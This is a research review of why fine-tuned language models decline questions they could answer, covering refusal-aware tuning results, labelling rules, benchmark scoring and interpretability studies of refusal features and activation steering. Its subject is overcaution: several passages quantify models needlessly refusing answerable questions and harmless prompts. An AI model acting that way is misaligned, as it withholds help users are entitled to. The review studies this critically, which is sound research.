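Zhu and colleagues ran the most useful comparison for tracing how correct answers are lost. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct under four conditions. Two used the untuned model, one with a plain prompt and one with a prompt that allows "I don't know". The third, ordinary tuning, trained the model on randomly chosen questions with their reference answers and no refusals. The fourth, refusal-aware tuning, used labels in the style of R-Tuning, with four "I don't know" examples for every real answer. The training sets had 10,000 examples for TriviaQA and 5,000 for MMLU. In each case, the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions.

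Each cell gives the percentages right, wrong and declined. For MMLU, the declined figure also includes any unusable responses. The score is the Truthful Helpfulness Score, in points.

| Model and condition | TriviaQA | Score | MMLU | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, plain prompt | 54.0 / 46.0 / 0 | 0 | 45.6 / 52.8 / 1.6 | 0 |
| Llama 2, "I don't know" allowed | 37.0 / 21.7 / 41.3 | 11.5 | 36.4 / 38.9 / 24.7 | 3.9 |
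| Llama 2, ordinary tuning | 48.6 / 44.5 / 6.9 | −3.7 | 46.9 / 53.1 / 0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 2, refusal-aware tuning | 41.3 / 18.3 / 40.4 | 19.7 | 44.5 / 39.6 / 15.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3, plain prompt | 66.8 / 33.2 / 0 | 0 | 66.8 / 33.1 / 0.1 | 0 |
| Llama 3, "I don't know" allowed | 53.9 / 20.8 / 25.3 | 12.0 | 50.0 / 17.0 / 33.0 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3, ordinary tuning | 55.0 / 38.1 / 6.9 | −21.8 | 69.5 / 30.5 / 0 | 8.0 |
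| Llama 3, refusal-aware tuning | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 | 18.8 | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 20.4 |

On TriviaQA, refusal-aware tuning lowered Llama 3's share of right answers by 21.4 points, from 66.8% to 45.4%. The "I don't know" labels don't explain the whole drop, because ordinary tuning, which has no such labels, lowered the share by 11.8 points, to 55.0%, which is over half as much. For Llama 2, refusal-aware tuning lowered the share by 12.7 points and ordinary tuning lowered it by 5.4, so ordinary tuning accounts for a little under half of the drop.

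The 11.8-point drop in right answers came partly from refusals and partly from more wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues tested the ordinarily tuned model with the prompt that allows "I don't know", and it declined 6.9% of the questions. Wrong answers rose by the remaining 4.9 points, from 33.2% to 38.1%. So even if the model had known the answer to every question it declined, right answers to at least 4.9% of the questions became wrong on balance, and a count of refusals would not include them.

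The labels may have caused more than 9.6 of the 21.4 points. The difference between the two losses is 9.6 points, but this equals the labels' share only if refusal-aware tuning does as much background damage as ordinary tuning. It may do less. The 87.7% result of Yang and colleagues suggests that training on answers the model doesn't know is harmful, and refusal-aware tuning leaves those answers out. It trains on only about 2,000 real answers, all to questions that the model tended to get right.

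The percentages do allow a rough estimate. For any tuned model:

known questions declined = fall in right answers + questions newly right − questions newly wrong

Refusal-aware tuning made Llama 3 decline 32% of the questions it knew (21.4 of 66.8 percentage points), assuming that newly right and newly wrong answers cancel out. If the tuning also did as much general damage to accuracy as ordinary tuning, this false-abstention rate is between about 14% and 25%, depending on how many of the 6.9% of questions that the ordinarily tuned model declined were ones it knew. Under the first assumption, the rate for Llama 2 is 24%. These are estimates from totals. Measuring the actual rate requires comparing the two versions' responses to each question, as Yang and colleagues do.

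Allowing Llama 3 to say "I don't know" lowered its share of right answers on TriviaQA by 12.9 points, slightly more than ordinary tuning did. The cause is clearer here because nobody changed the model. It declined 25.3% of the questions, about half of which it got right when it had to answer. Declining at random would have been little worse, since the model gets two thirds of all the questions right.

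Whether tuning is better than prompting depends on the model. With Llama 3, refusal-aware tuning lowered the share of right answers by 8.5 points and the share of wrong answers by 7.6 points compared with the prompt alone. The prompt is therefore slightly better for Llama 3 if a wrong answer is no worse than a missing right one. With Llama 2, tuning produced more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the prompt did.

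### Multiple choice

The losses look much smaller on MMLU. Refusal-aware tuning lowered Llama 3's right answers by 2.9 points and Llama 2's by 1.1, while cutting wrong answers by more than 11 points in each case. However, comparing against the untuned model may understate the loss. Ordinary tuning raised Llama 3's score from 66.8% to 69.5%, so the "I don't know" labels may have reduced its right answers by closer to 5.6 points, partly offset by what the model gained from practising on exam questions.

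Zhu and colleagues also tuned the models differently for the two tests. For TriviaQA they adjusted all of a model's parameters, but for MMLU they used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a much smaller set of added ones. This may be one reason why ordinary tuning did harm on only one of the tests.

A small addition to the training data can greatly increase the share of answerable questions that a model declines. Yang and colleagues tested their 13-billion-parameter Multisample model on MMLU after training it only on trivia, and it declined 4.2% of the questions that the untuned model had got right. When they added 284 MMLU questions to the 8,000 trivia questions and trained it again, that rate rose to 44.6% and accuracy fell from 49.9% to 33.7%. The share of unknown questions that it declined also rose, from 9.5% to 79.0%.

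The 44.6% probably overstates the harm, because the untuned model's 47.2% on MMLU includes lucky guesses. By the same rough estimate used for Llama 2 7B Chat, it knew about 30% of the answers and guessed another 18% correctly. A model that declined only those lucky guesses would have a rate of about 37% without losing any knowledge. The tuned model's accuracy of 33.7% is close to the 30% this estimate predicts for a model that has stopped guessing. The measure works much better on open questions, where a blind guess is almost never right.

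### A figure for reinforcement learning

The rates given so far come from training on fixed labels, the method used in 2023 and 2024. For reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues compared models' responses before and after training with TruthRL. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, an average of 84.3% of the questions the trained models declined were ones they had got wrong before training. About 16% of the refusals were therefore needless, compared with 29% for Cheng and colleagues' supervised tuning and roughly half for Llama 3 in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

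This is encouraging, but it's a share of refusals, not of the questions the model could answer, and it depends heavily on how hard the questions are. If a model gets only 10% of questions right, 90% of its refusals will be justified even when it declines at random. On TriviaQA, the trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 72.7% of the questions. If 16% of its refusals were needless there too, it needlessly declined about 4% of all questions. Assuming it could originally answer between half and two thirds of them, its false-abstention rate would be between 6% and 9%. That is similar to the best results of Yang and colleagues, but the estimate relies on an average across other tests and a guess about the model's starting accuracy.

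### What public leaderboards leave out

Companies don't usually release the untuned version of a commercial model, so outsiders can't compare its answers before and after. They have to rely on benchmarks that test only the finished model. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe one of the best known, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs. It consists of 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With c, p, i and a for the numbers of each, the main measures are:

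Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The index scores an abstention 0 whether the refusal was needless or justified, and SimpleQA's "not attempted" grade also covers both. The index is therefore an incomplete measure of how well a model answers and how well it judges its own knowledge, though Jackson and colleagues present it as complete.

Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, was 16% accurate and had a hallucination rate of 26%. That rate applies to the 84% of questions it did not get fully right, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all the questions and either declined or half answered the other 62%. Its score would be the same whether it could have answered none of those 62% or a third of them, though in the second case it knew more than twice as much as its accuracy suggests. Jackson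 and colleagues class it among the models with lower knowledge and higher reliability, but a model that knows a good deal and declines too readily would be put in the same group.

They acknowledge a related weakness. A model that declined all 6,000 questions would score 0 and rank fourth among the 36 models they tested, since only three scored above 0. They say this is rare in practice, because the lowest share of questions a model attempted was 42% and the next lowest was 65%. But over-abstention can matter even when a model declines only some questions. The model that attempted 42% may well have been able to answer some of the other 58%.

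The benchmark is now at version 1.1, and its main measure is called the Net Score. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, the score still rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and has no penalty for declining. The page lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. If Artificial Analysis still calculates the rate as it did in 2025, the model gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it did not get right, and must have declined or half answered the rest of those questions. That could mean excellent judgement, a lot of needless caution, or some of each.

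The benchmark also counts toward the company's overall ranking of models, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. According to Raschka, in *aa intelligence index*, version 5.0 gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate, presumably one minus the hallucination rate, a weight of 5%. Needless refusals count against a model in the index because they lower its accuracy, but they also lower its hallucination rate by adding questions to the denominator.

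Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions right, gets 300 wrong and declines 300. If the index uses the plain percentages, the model scores 4 points for accuracy and 2.5 for not hallucinating, or 6.5 in total. Suppose further training makes it decline another 100 questions it would have got right and another 100 it would have got wrong. It then scores 3 points for accuracy and about 3.6 for not hallucinating, or 6.6 in total, so its score rises slightly even though it gives a quarter fewer right answers.

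More elaborate scoring of the same responses would not fix this, because they don't show what the model would have answered. Artificial Analysis could find out by asking the declined questions again and requiring an answer. Some models might still decline, and a few guesses would be right by luck, though rarely on questions that ask for an exact name, date or number.

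## Do the training labels put known questions on the wrong side?

Refusal-aware tuning teaches a model to decline questions that its training labels class as unknown. If the model can answer one of those questions, it learns a needless refusal, so wrong labels are a plausible cause of over-abstention. A label could be wrong because the model happened to answer incorrectly when researchers tested it, because a very similar question got the opposite target, or because the model learned the answer after the labelling. The evidence is much better for some of these explanations than for others.

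### Bad luck and strict rules

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time. If the label depends on a single try, the question is labelled unknown 30% of the time. Cheng and colleagues require ten right answers out of ten. The chance of that is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%, so the question is labelled unknown 97% of the time. If five right answers out of ten are enough, it is labelled unknown only about 5% of the time. The table gives the chance of an unknown label for other questions, assuming that the tries are independent.

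| Chance of being right per try | One answer | Ten answers, all must be right | Ten answers, five must be right | Ten answers, one must be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 30% | 97% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 70% | nearly 100% | 85% | 3% |
| 10% | 90% | nearly 100% | 99.8% | 35% |

The ten-out-of-ten rule labels the 70% question unknown 97% of the time mostly because it sets a stricter standard for knowing. A noisy label would often change in a second round of labelling, but two rounds of this rule disagree about the question only about 5% of the time, compared with 42% for two rounds of single answers. The rule is noisiest for questions the model answers correctly about 93% of the time, which are about equally likely to get either label.

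Noise and strictness should also affect the tuned model differently, because random errors partly cancel out over many examples, while a strict threshold pushes every borderline question toward refusal. Suppose the training set has 1,000 questions like the 70% one, and the model treats them all alike. If each label comes from a single answer, about 300 of the questions get a refusal as the target and 700 get the right answer, so the model's most likely response should still be an answer. Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, about 970 get a refusal, and the model learns to decline nearly all of them. Errors from single answers matter more for questions the model gets right about half the time, because about half of their targets are refusals.

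Taking a model's most likely answer removes the randomness of sampling, but that answer still depends on the prompt. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with PaLM 2-S, a Google model not yet trained to follow instructions. They asked the model each question in ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples. For each prompt they collected the most likely answer and 16 sampled ones, or 170 answers per question. When they asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the most likely answer was "Punta Gorda", which is correct, with some sets of examples and "Belmopan" with others.

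They sorted the questions into four groups. For 24%, the model's most likely answer was right with every prompt. For 23%, it was right with only some prompts, and for another 17%, only sampled answers were ever right. The model never answered the remaining 36% correctly. So between 24% and 64% of the questions count as known, depending on which groups are included. If a researcher asks each question once with one prompt, whether a question in the 23% group is classed as known depends partly on luck.

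Gekhman and colleagues also checked their labels, which few studies do. If a question is unknown, a model tuned on other questions should still get it wrong. Their tuned models got at most 3.2% of the test questions labelled unknown right. When they labelled with fewer than ten prompts, the models got more of the "unknown" questions right. This is good evidence that using fewer prompts labels some known questions as unknown. It doesn't show how many extra refusals this would cause, since they didn't tune a model to abstain using those labels.

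A more recent labelling rule has the same problem with borderline facts. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) labels the individual claims in long responses by asking the untuned model five questions about each claim, twice each. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get at least one supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. If 70% of a model's answers support a claim and the rest contradict it, the rule labels the claim unknown about 52% of the time.

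### Similar questions, opposite targets

Zhu and colleagues suggest a different problem, which they call static conflict. A model represents each question internally as a long list of numbers. If two questions have nearly the same representation, but the training target is an answer for one and "I don't know" for the other, the model can't easily learn both and may decline the question it knows.

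To measure this, they take the representation from the model's last layer and compare questions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. For each "I don't know" example, they find the most similar example that kept its answer. The conflict rate is then:

conflict rate = ("I don't know" examples whose closest answered example is more similar than a threshold) ÷ (all "I don't know" examples)

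Suppose five "I don't know" examples have similarities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.93 and 0.90 to their closest answered examples. Two of the five exceed the threshold of 0.97 that Zhu and colleagues use, so the rate is 40%.

They explain the conflicts by saying that correctness can jump between similar questions, while certainty, meaning how settled the model is on an answer, changes smoothly. The conclusion seems right, but the proof has a gap. They argue that a small change in the representation can make the probability of the right answer jump, but that probability is a smooth function of the representation, and they calculate its gradient themselves. Correctness can differ between similar questions because it also depends on the answer key, which is not part of the model.

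If a model gives options A to D probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% on two exam questions, its certainty is the same for both, because certainty depends only on those four numbers. Zhu and colleagues measure certainty on multiple-choice questions by entropy, which is about 1.09 here. But if the right answer is A for the first question and B for the second, correctness is 60% and 20% respectively. With a correctness threshold of 50%, the first question keeps its answer and the second becomes an "I don't know" example, even though the model's probabilities give no reason for more caution on the second.

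The evidence is mainly plots. Zhu and colleagues plot the questions in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar items close together. When they label by correctness alone, the known and unknown questions from MMLU overlap heavily for Llama 3 8B Instruct, as they do for Llama 2 7B Chat and on TriviaQA. When they also keep only the known questions on which the model is most certain and the unknown ones on which it is least certain, the overlap shrinks and the conflict rate falls, by a lot on MMLU and less clearly on TriviaQA.

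Some of that improvement follows from the selection, because dropping everything in the middle of the certainty scale would separate the two groups on any feature related to certainty, whether or not the overlap was causing refusals. The conflict rate is also a crude measure, since an unknown example with one close answered neighbour and fifty close unknown ones counts as a full conflict. On MMLU, all the prompts share a layout and end with "Answer:", where the representation is taken, so two questions on unrelated subjects may have similar representations only because the model favours the same answer letter.

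More importantly, the plots show the training data, not the tuned model's refusals. A direct test would check whether the tuned model declines known questions held out of training more often when they lie close to "I don't know" examples. Zhu and colleagues don't report one. They did tune models on data filtered by certainty, and right answers rose on TriviaQA but fell on MMLU.

When a model can't tell known questions from unknown ones, training on equal numbers of answers and refusals can lead to too few refusals. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tuned models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with refusals as targets, and 1,000 they had answered correctly, with their answers kept. When the wrong answers drew on things the model associated with the subject, the tuned model declined only 33% of new questions of that kind. The paper's explanation is that the internal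 states behind such answers are too varied for the model to learn a consistent pattern of refusal.

Zhu and colleagues trained on four refusals for every answer. If a model can't tell which questions in a group to answer, and 80% of the targets in that group are refusals, it lowers its loss by declining them all. I suspect this ratio matters more than the overlap in whether the model declines too often, but none of these studies varied the two separately.

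### Labels that go out of date

A model may start answering "Canberra" halfway through training while the training label is still a refusal. Zhu and colleagues call this dynamic conflict and consider it a major cause of over-abstention.

To test this, they tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on questions it already answered correctly with near certainty, which adds no new facts. They call this rehearsal training. They then scored every question again, using the probability of the right option on MMLU and ten attempts at each question on TriviaQA. Of the 5,175 MMLU questions where the right option started below 50% probability, 69% scored higher after rehearsal on 1,000 examples.

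That figure sounds like a lot of new knowledge, but any rise counts, however small. A question whose right option went from 5% to 6% is one of the 69%, and the model would still get it wrong. The same data also show what happened to the questions that started at 50% or more:

| Test and number of rehearsal examples | Started below 50% | Of these, rose | Started at 50% or more | Of these, rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
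| MMLU, 1,000 | 5,175 | 69% | 8,867 | 13% |
| TriviaQA, 1,000 | 42,457 | 12% | 45,165 | 9% |
| TriviaQA, 8,000 | 42,457 | 23% | 45,165 | 4% |

On MMLU, scores rose for most of the low questions and for few of the high ones. This pattern would appear if the model had simply become less confident. With four options, spreading the probability more evenly pulls every option towards 25%, so the right option's probability rises if it started below 25% and falls if it started above. This may not be the whole explanation, because some of the high questions started near 100% and had little room to rise. But we can't tell from the 69% whether the model learned or became less confident in general.

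MMLU scores suggest that most of the rise is not learning. The questions that rose make up about 25% of MMLU, but when Zhu and colleagues gave the same model ordinary tuning on MMLU, its score went up by only 2.7 points. That training used different examples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that few of the rises turned wrong answers into right ones. Counting the questions that crossed the 50% threshold would have been more useful, since only those would have got a different label.

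The TriviaQA figures are lower and partly reflect luck. If a model gets a question right 30% of the time both before and after rehearsal, ten new tries will produce more correct answers than the first ten about 40% of the time, and each such case counts as an improvement. Ordinary tuning on TriviaQA also made both tested models less accurate, so newly learned answers probably don't explain much of the over-abstention there.

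Gekhman and colleagues found that accuracy shifted on questions the model half knew, meaning those where its most likely answer was right with only some prompts. After tuning, accuracy on these questions was 60.1% if the training examples were all well-known facts and 69.9% if they were all half-known ones. Accuracy on truly unknown questions hardly changed. So dynamic conflict probably does occur, but mostly with borderline questions, whose labels are also the most sensitive to chance and to the choice of threshold.

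### What unfamiliar facts teach a model

Refusal-aware tuning is based on the idea that training a model on unfamiliar answers teaches it to guess. Two studies from 2024 tested this idea by changing the training data.

Gekhman and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of unknown facts in it. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If they stopped training when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. After 50 passes, when the model had memorised everything, the unknown facts did real harm. The relationship was close to a straight line:

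accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the training set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

By this formula, a model that has learned a training set of only known facts gets about 44% of test questions right, and one that has learned a set of the same size in which half the facts are unknown gets about 36%. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the training. For example, a model trained on unfamiliar locations could get worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model was learning to give answers it had no knowledge to support.

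They also replaced the unknown half of the targets with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without the replacement, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. The higher accuracy is worth the lost answers for many purposes, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 43.0% to about 36.3%. Declining the same number of questions at random would have lowered that share by about 18 points instead of 6.7.

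That remaining loss of right answers matters because these labels were unusually clean. A question got a refusal as its target only if none of 170 answers was right, so hardly any known questions can have been labelled unknown. Forgetting may explain some of the loss, and so may the high share of refusals, which were half the training targets although only 36% of the questions in the collection were unknown. Even so, the result suggests that mislabelling can't explain all over-abstention.

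Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a model can't work out the target for an unfamiliar question, it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of response unfamiliar questions usually get. They call this an intelligent "blind guess" and expect the model to respond this way to new unfamiliar questions.

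Kang and colleagues tested how the answers to unfamiliar training questions affect a model's predictions by tuning Llama 2 7B on MMLU. In one version, the right answers to those questions were spread evenly over the four options, and in the other they were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split and the second's approached half B and half C. Likewise, a model whose unfamiliar examples all have "I don't know" as their target should fall back on "I don't know", and they found this on TriviaQA.

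This helps explain why a strict labelling rule is risky. The model learns from the labels how much doubt calls for a refusal, so if they class the 70% questions as unknown, it will refuse even when its doubt is mild. This is an extrapolation, though, because Kang and colleagues say that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions and that partly familiar ones need more work.

Later research has mostly tested the effect on hallucination. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for mixing several kinds of knowledge in one training set and tries to separate them, although Gekhman and colleagues had also trained on single categories. Becker and colleagues used ordinary instruction data instead of short questions. They rewrote 3,468 responses to contain only claims that Qwen3-4B-Base could recall, with a refusal where too little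 remained. They also report reproducing the effect of unknown claims on hallucination by varying only the share of known claims in otherwise identical data.

The model tuned on responses rewritten to match its knowledge declined 252 of 500 requests for short biographies, compared with 4 after ordinary tuning. The share of its claims that were true rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the number of true claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Nearly all the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinarily tuned model made things up. On a second test, about entities of many kinds, the model declined 55 of 500 requests, including some about well-known entities. Most of these refusals were also justified, but a few were needless.

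### Which causes have researchers tested?

Kang and colleagues also ran the best experiment on where the labels go. They tuned one model to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar TriviaQA questions, and another with the same number of "I don't know" targets placed without regard to familiarity. The second model declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate. Since both models were trained on the same number of refusals, the placement must have caused the difference. However, no real method mislabels nearly as many questions, so the experiment shows that misplaced labels can cause needless refusals but not how many refusals ordinary labelling errors cause.

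Cheng and colleagues also changed the labels, in a more realistic but less controlled way. When they tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on labels made for Mistral, needless refusals rose from 19.2% to 27.7% of all questions, and the false-abstention rate rose from 43% to 61%. With labels made for Baichuan 2, the figures rose to 36.4% and 81%. But the borrowed labels also contained more refusals, and the experiment with different thresholds has the same problem.

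Luo and colleagues showed that the content of the training targets matters. Their models declined more often when 2.5% of the training responses were rewritten as abstentions, and less often when the new responses gave answers. Deleting the same examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Their main measure was the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines, which gives little evidence about lost right answers, although they report no systematic fall in accuracy.

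Interventions support the claims that unknown facts in the training data cause errors, that "I don't know" targets cause refusals, and that misplaced targets can cause needless refusals. The evidence that static conflict causes over-abstention is mostly correlational, consisting of overlapping representations and a filtering test with mixed results. Rehearsal training is an intervention, but it only shows that scores move during tuning, and nobody checked whether the model later declined the questions whose scores rose. The evidence for sampling noise is arithmetic and the label checks by Gekhman and colleagues. To settle how much sampling noise matters, researchers would have to label one set of questions by several rules, train on the same number of refusals each time, and compare which known questions each model declines.

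## What inside the model decides whether it declines?

Wrong labels can't explain all over-abstention, so tuning may also change the step between recalling an answer and giving it. Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, has started to describe that step. Researchers search a model's activations, the lists of numbers its layers use to represent a question, for patterns that accompany a refusal. They then alter those numbers to see whether the response changes.

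### Refusal as the starting point

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answers or declines a question about a person. They broke the model's activations into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with one recognisable idea, and mapped which features raise or lower the chance of a given next word. They then turned features up or down to check the map.

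Itai and colleagues describe a default refusal circuit in a language model. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and gave no answer, largely because of a group of features they labelled "can't answer". Features that respond to almost any user message activate this group, so the model is inclined to decline by default. When they asked the same question about Michael Jordan, features for a familiar name and a known answer suppressed the group, and the model replied "Basketball".

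Turning up the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Turning them down on the Jordan question sometimes made it answer with a word such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. This amounts to a needless refusal, because the researchers hadn't removed any facts about Jordan. But turning up the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers think they found only part of the mechanism.

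Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Researchers can then see which inputs activate each feature. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a person or thing as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones, such as "Wilson Brown" and the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

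These features were found in the base model, before chat training, and then turned up in the chat version. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, turning up the unknown-name feature raised refusals to almost 100% on 100 questions about unknown names. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the feature's influence from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The added push was about twice the size of the activations themselves, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. Chat training probably connects refusals to a signal the model already has, since the features exist before it.

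That signal depends on recognising a name, which a model can do without knowing the answer. Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the known-name features were active and held back the refusal. By the same logic, a model probably sometimes refuses a question about an obscure person even when it knows the answer.

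### What a general readiness to decline would look like

These findings suggest that tuning can make a model more likely to decline in general without making it better at recognising unknown questions. Suppose a model declines when u + b passes a threshold, where u is an internal score for how unfamiliar a question seems and b is a bias that is the same for every question. Tuning can then increase refusals either by raising b or by making u better at separating known from unknown questions.

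Suppose u follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for known questions and on 1 for unknown ones, and the model declines when u is above 1.5. It then declines about 7% of known questions and 31% of unknown ones. Raising b by 1 lowers the cutoff to 0.5, which increases these rates to 31% and 69%. If tuning instead moved the centre for unknown questions from 1 to 2, the model would also decline 69% of them, but still only 7% of the known ones.

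If tuning mainly raises b, a tuned model should decline more known questions whenever it declines more unknown ones, and its activations should separate known from unknown questions no better than before. It should still answer the declined known questions correctly when forced to. If b also covers other reasons for declining, the model should refuse more harmless requests that have nothing to do with missing knowledge.

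*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* sorts the errors of Llama 3 8B into two kinds by blocking the flow of information from the name in the question and measuring how much the output changes. A small change means that the model made up its answer with little help from the name, while a large one means that it followed a real association to a wrong conclusion, as when a model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago.

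After being tuned to decline questions of the made-up kind, the model declined 82% of new ones, but only 28% of those with a misleading association. It declined questions it had answered correctly at about the same rate, 29.5%. So the tuned model seems to respond to whether it has any associations with a name, and hardly at all to whether its answer is right.

The activations contained more information than the tuned model used. The same researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to separate made-up answers from right ones. Its AUROC was 0.93, meaning it rated a random made-up answer as more suspect than a random right answer 93% of the time. If its scores followed bell curves, a probe that good could flag 82% of the made-up answers and about 12% of the right ones, well below 29.5%. For misleading associations, the best probe reached only 0.69, so the activations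 held much less information for tuning to use on those questions.

But the hypothesis does not hold in general. The 13-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues tuned declined far more unknown questions and slightly fewer known ones than it did with the prompt alone. Raising b can't produce both changes. Tuning must have improved either the model's ability to tell unknown questions from known ones or its use of a signal it already had.

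### Two kinds of refusal in one model

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same models to decline for lack of knowledge and to refuse for safety, to find out whether the two behaviors share a mechanism. They started from the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used the refusal-aware method of Zhu and colleagues for knowledge and FalseReject, which trains a model to refuse dangerous requests while answering harmless ones, for safety. They applied each method alone, both methods one after the other in each order, and both mixed together.

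The table shows percentages for two kinds of refusal, in the order Llama, Qwen, Gemma. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution.

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | TriviaQA questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the chat version | 26.4 / 35.3 / 82.8 | 17.2 / 24.5 / 12.2 |
| Knowledge only | 59.6 / 54.8 / 68.6 | 39.7 / 45.2 / 37.5 |
| Safety only | 12.4 / 20.4 / 79.6 | 32.3 / 40.0 / 41.9 |
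| Knowledge, then safety | 15.2 / 18.2 / 32.4 | 30.5 / 43.6 / 23.7 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 74.8 / 65.8 / 84.2 | 49.5 / 43.6 / 44.9 |

Knowledge tuning was meant to teach the models to recognise missing knowledge, but on its own it also more than doubled Llama's refusals of harmless prompts and raised Qwen's by about 20 percentage points. This would be expected if the same readiness to decline drives both refusals and "I don't know" answers. Gemma, however, refused fewer harmless prompts after the tuning, having started from a very high rate.

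The models refused two to five times as many harmless prompts when knowledge tuning came last as when safety tuning came last, and they also did worse on general exams. Son and colleagues suggest that training on safety first broadly suppresses responses. For Llama and Qwen, knowledge tuning seems the more likely cause, judging by the table. They refused only 12% and 20% of harmless prompts after safety tuning alone, and refusals jumped after the knowledge tuning that followed.

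But a single bias can't explain the whole table. Safety tuning lowered the refusal rate on harmless prompts in all three models and raised it on trivia questions by 15 to 30 points. If one b governed both rates, they would have moved in the same direction.

Son and colleagues then looked for what the two kinds of refusal share in the activations. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on matching topics. Each set has one prompt that should be refused because its subject does not exist, one that should be refused on safety grounds, and an answerable version of each. For each kind of refusal, the average difference in activations between the refused prompts and their answerable versions gives a refusal direction. At the layer where the knowledge and safety directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79.

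Refusals for missing knowledge and refusals for safety differ mainly in the last layers. In those layers, the shared part of their directions makes words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely. The part that differs makes words like "presently" more likely for missing knowledge, and "illegal" or "privacy" for safety. Son and colleagues conclude that a model selects refusal first and the reason for it later.

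The overlap is probably overstated, because their knowledge prompts come from sensitive areas such as fraud, weapons and stalking. One asks for a film character's phone number, and its safety counterpart asks for the number of a resident in the user's building. A model might decline the first request partly on privacy grounds. Itai and colleagues made their knowledge questions from ordinary search queries, swapping real names for invented ones, and got a cosine of only 0.19 between the knowledge and safety directions in Qwen3-4B. That is still well above chance, since unrelated directions in a model of that size typically have cosines of about 0.02.

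Training changed the models' behaviour much more than it changed these internal measurements. Probes that separated knowledge refusals from answerable prompts were 95% to 96% accurate on all three models before tuning and 96% after it. A probe trained on Llama's safety refusals also recognised its knowledge refusals about 85% of the time, whichever kind of tuning came first. This fits the hypothesis, since a probe measures how well the activations separate two groups, not how readily the model declines.

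This is weak support, however, because Son and colleagues kept only the sets in which all six models, tuned and untuned, already refused and answered as intended. This filter left the probes almost no room to improve and removed the borderline questions on which over-abstention is most likely.

### Pushing a model towards refusal

A more direct test is activation steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations, or subtract it, while the model is running. Son and colleagues added the knowledge and safety directions to their three tuned models. Both directions made the models decline more prompts they would otherwise have answered. The effect was strong in Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. Itai and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B in the same way and also got more needless refusals, while random directions had no such effect.

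Intervening on one kind of refusal also affected another. When asked who played Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*, Qwen3-4B expressed uncertainty. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the safety direction, it named an actress who does not exist. Weakening refusals to recover lost answers may therefore produce more false answers and may also weaken the model's safety behaviour.

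All of these interventions, including those on Haiku and the Gemma models, altered models that had already been trained. They show that a push towards refusal is enough to make a model decline a question it can answer. This doesn't establish that refusal-aware tuning works the same way.

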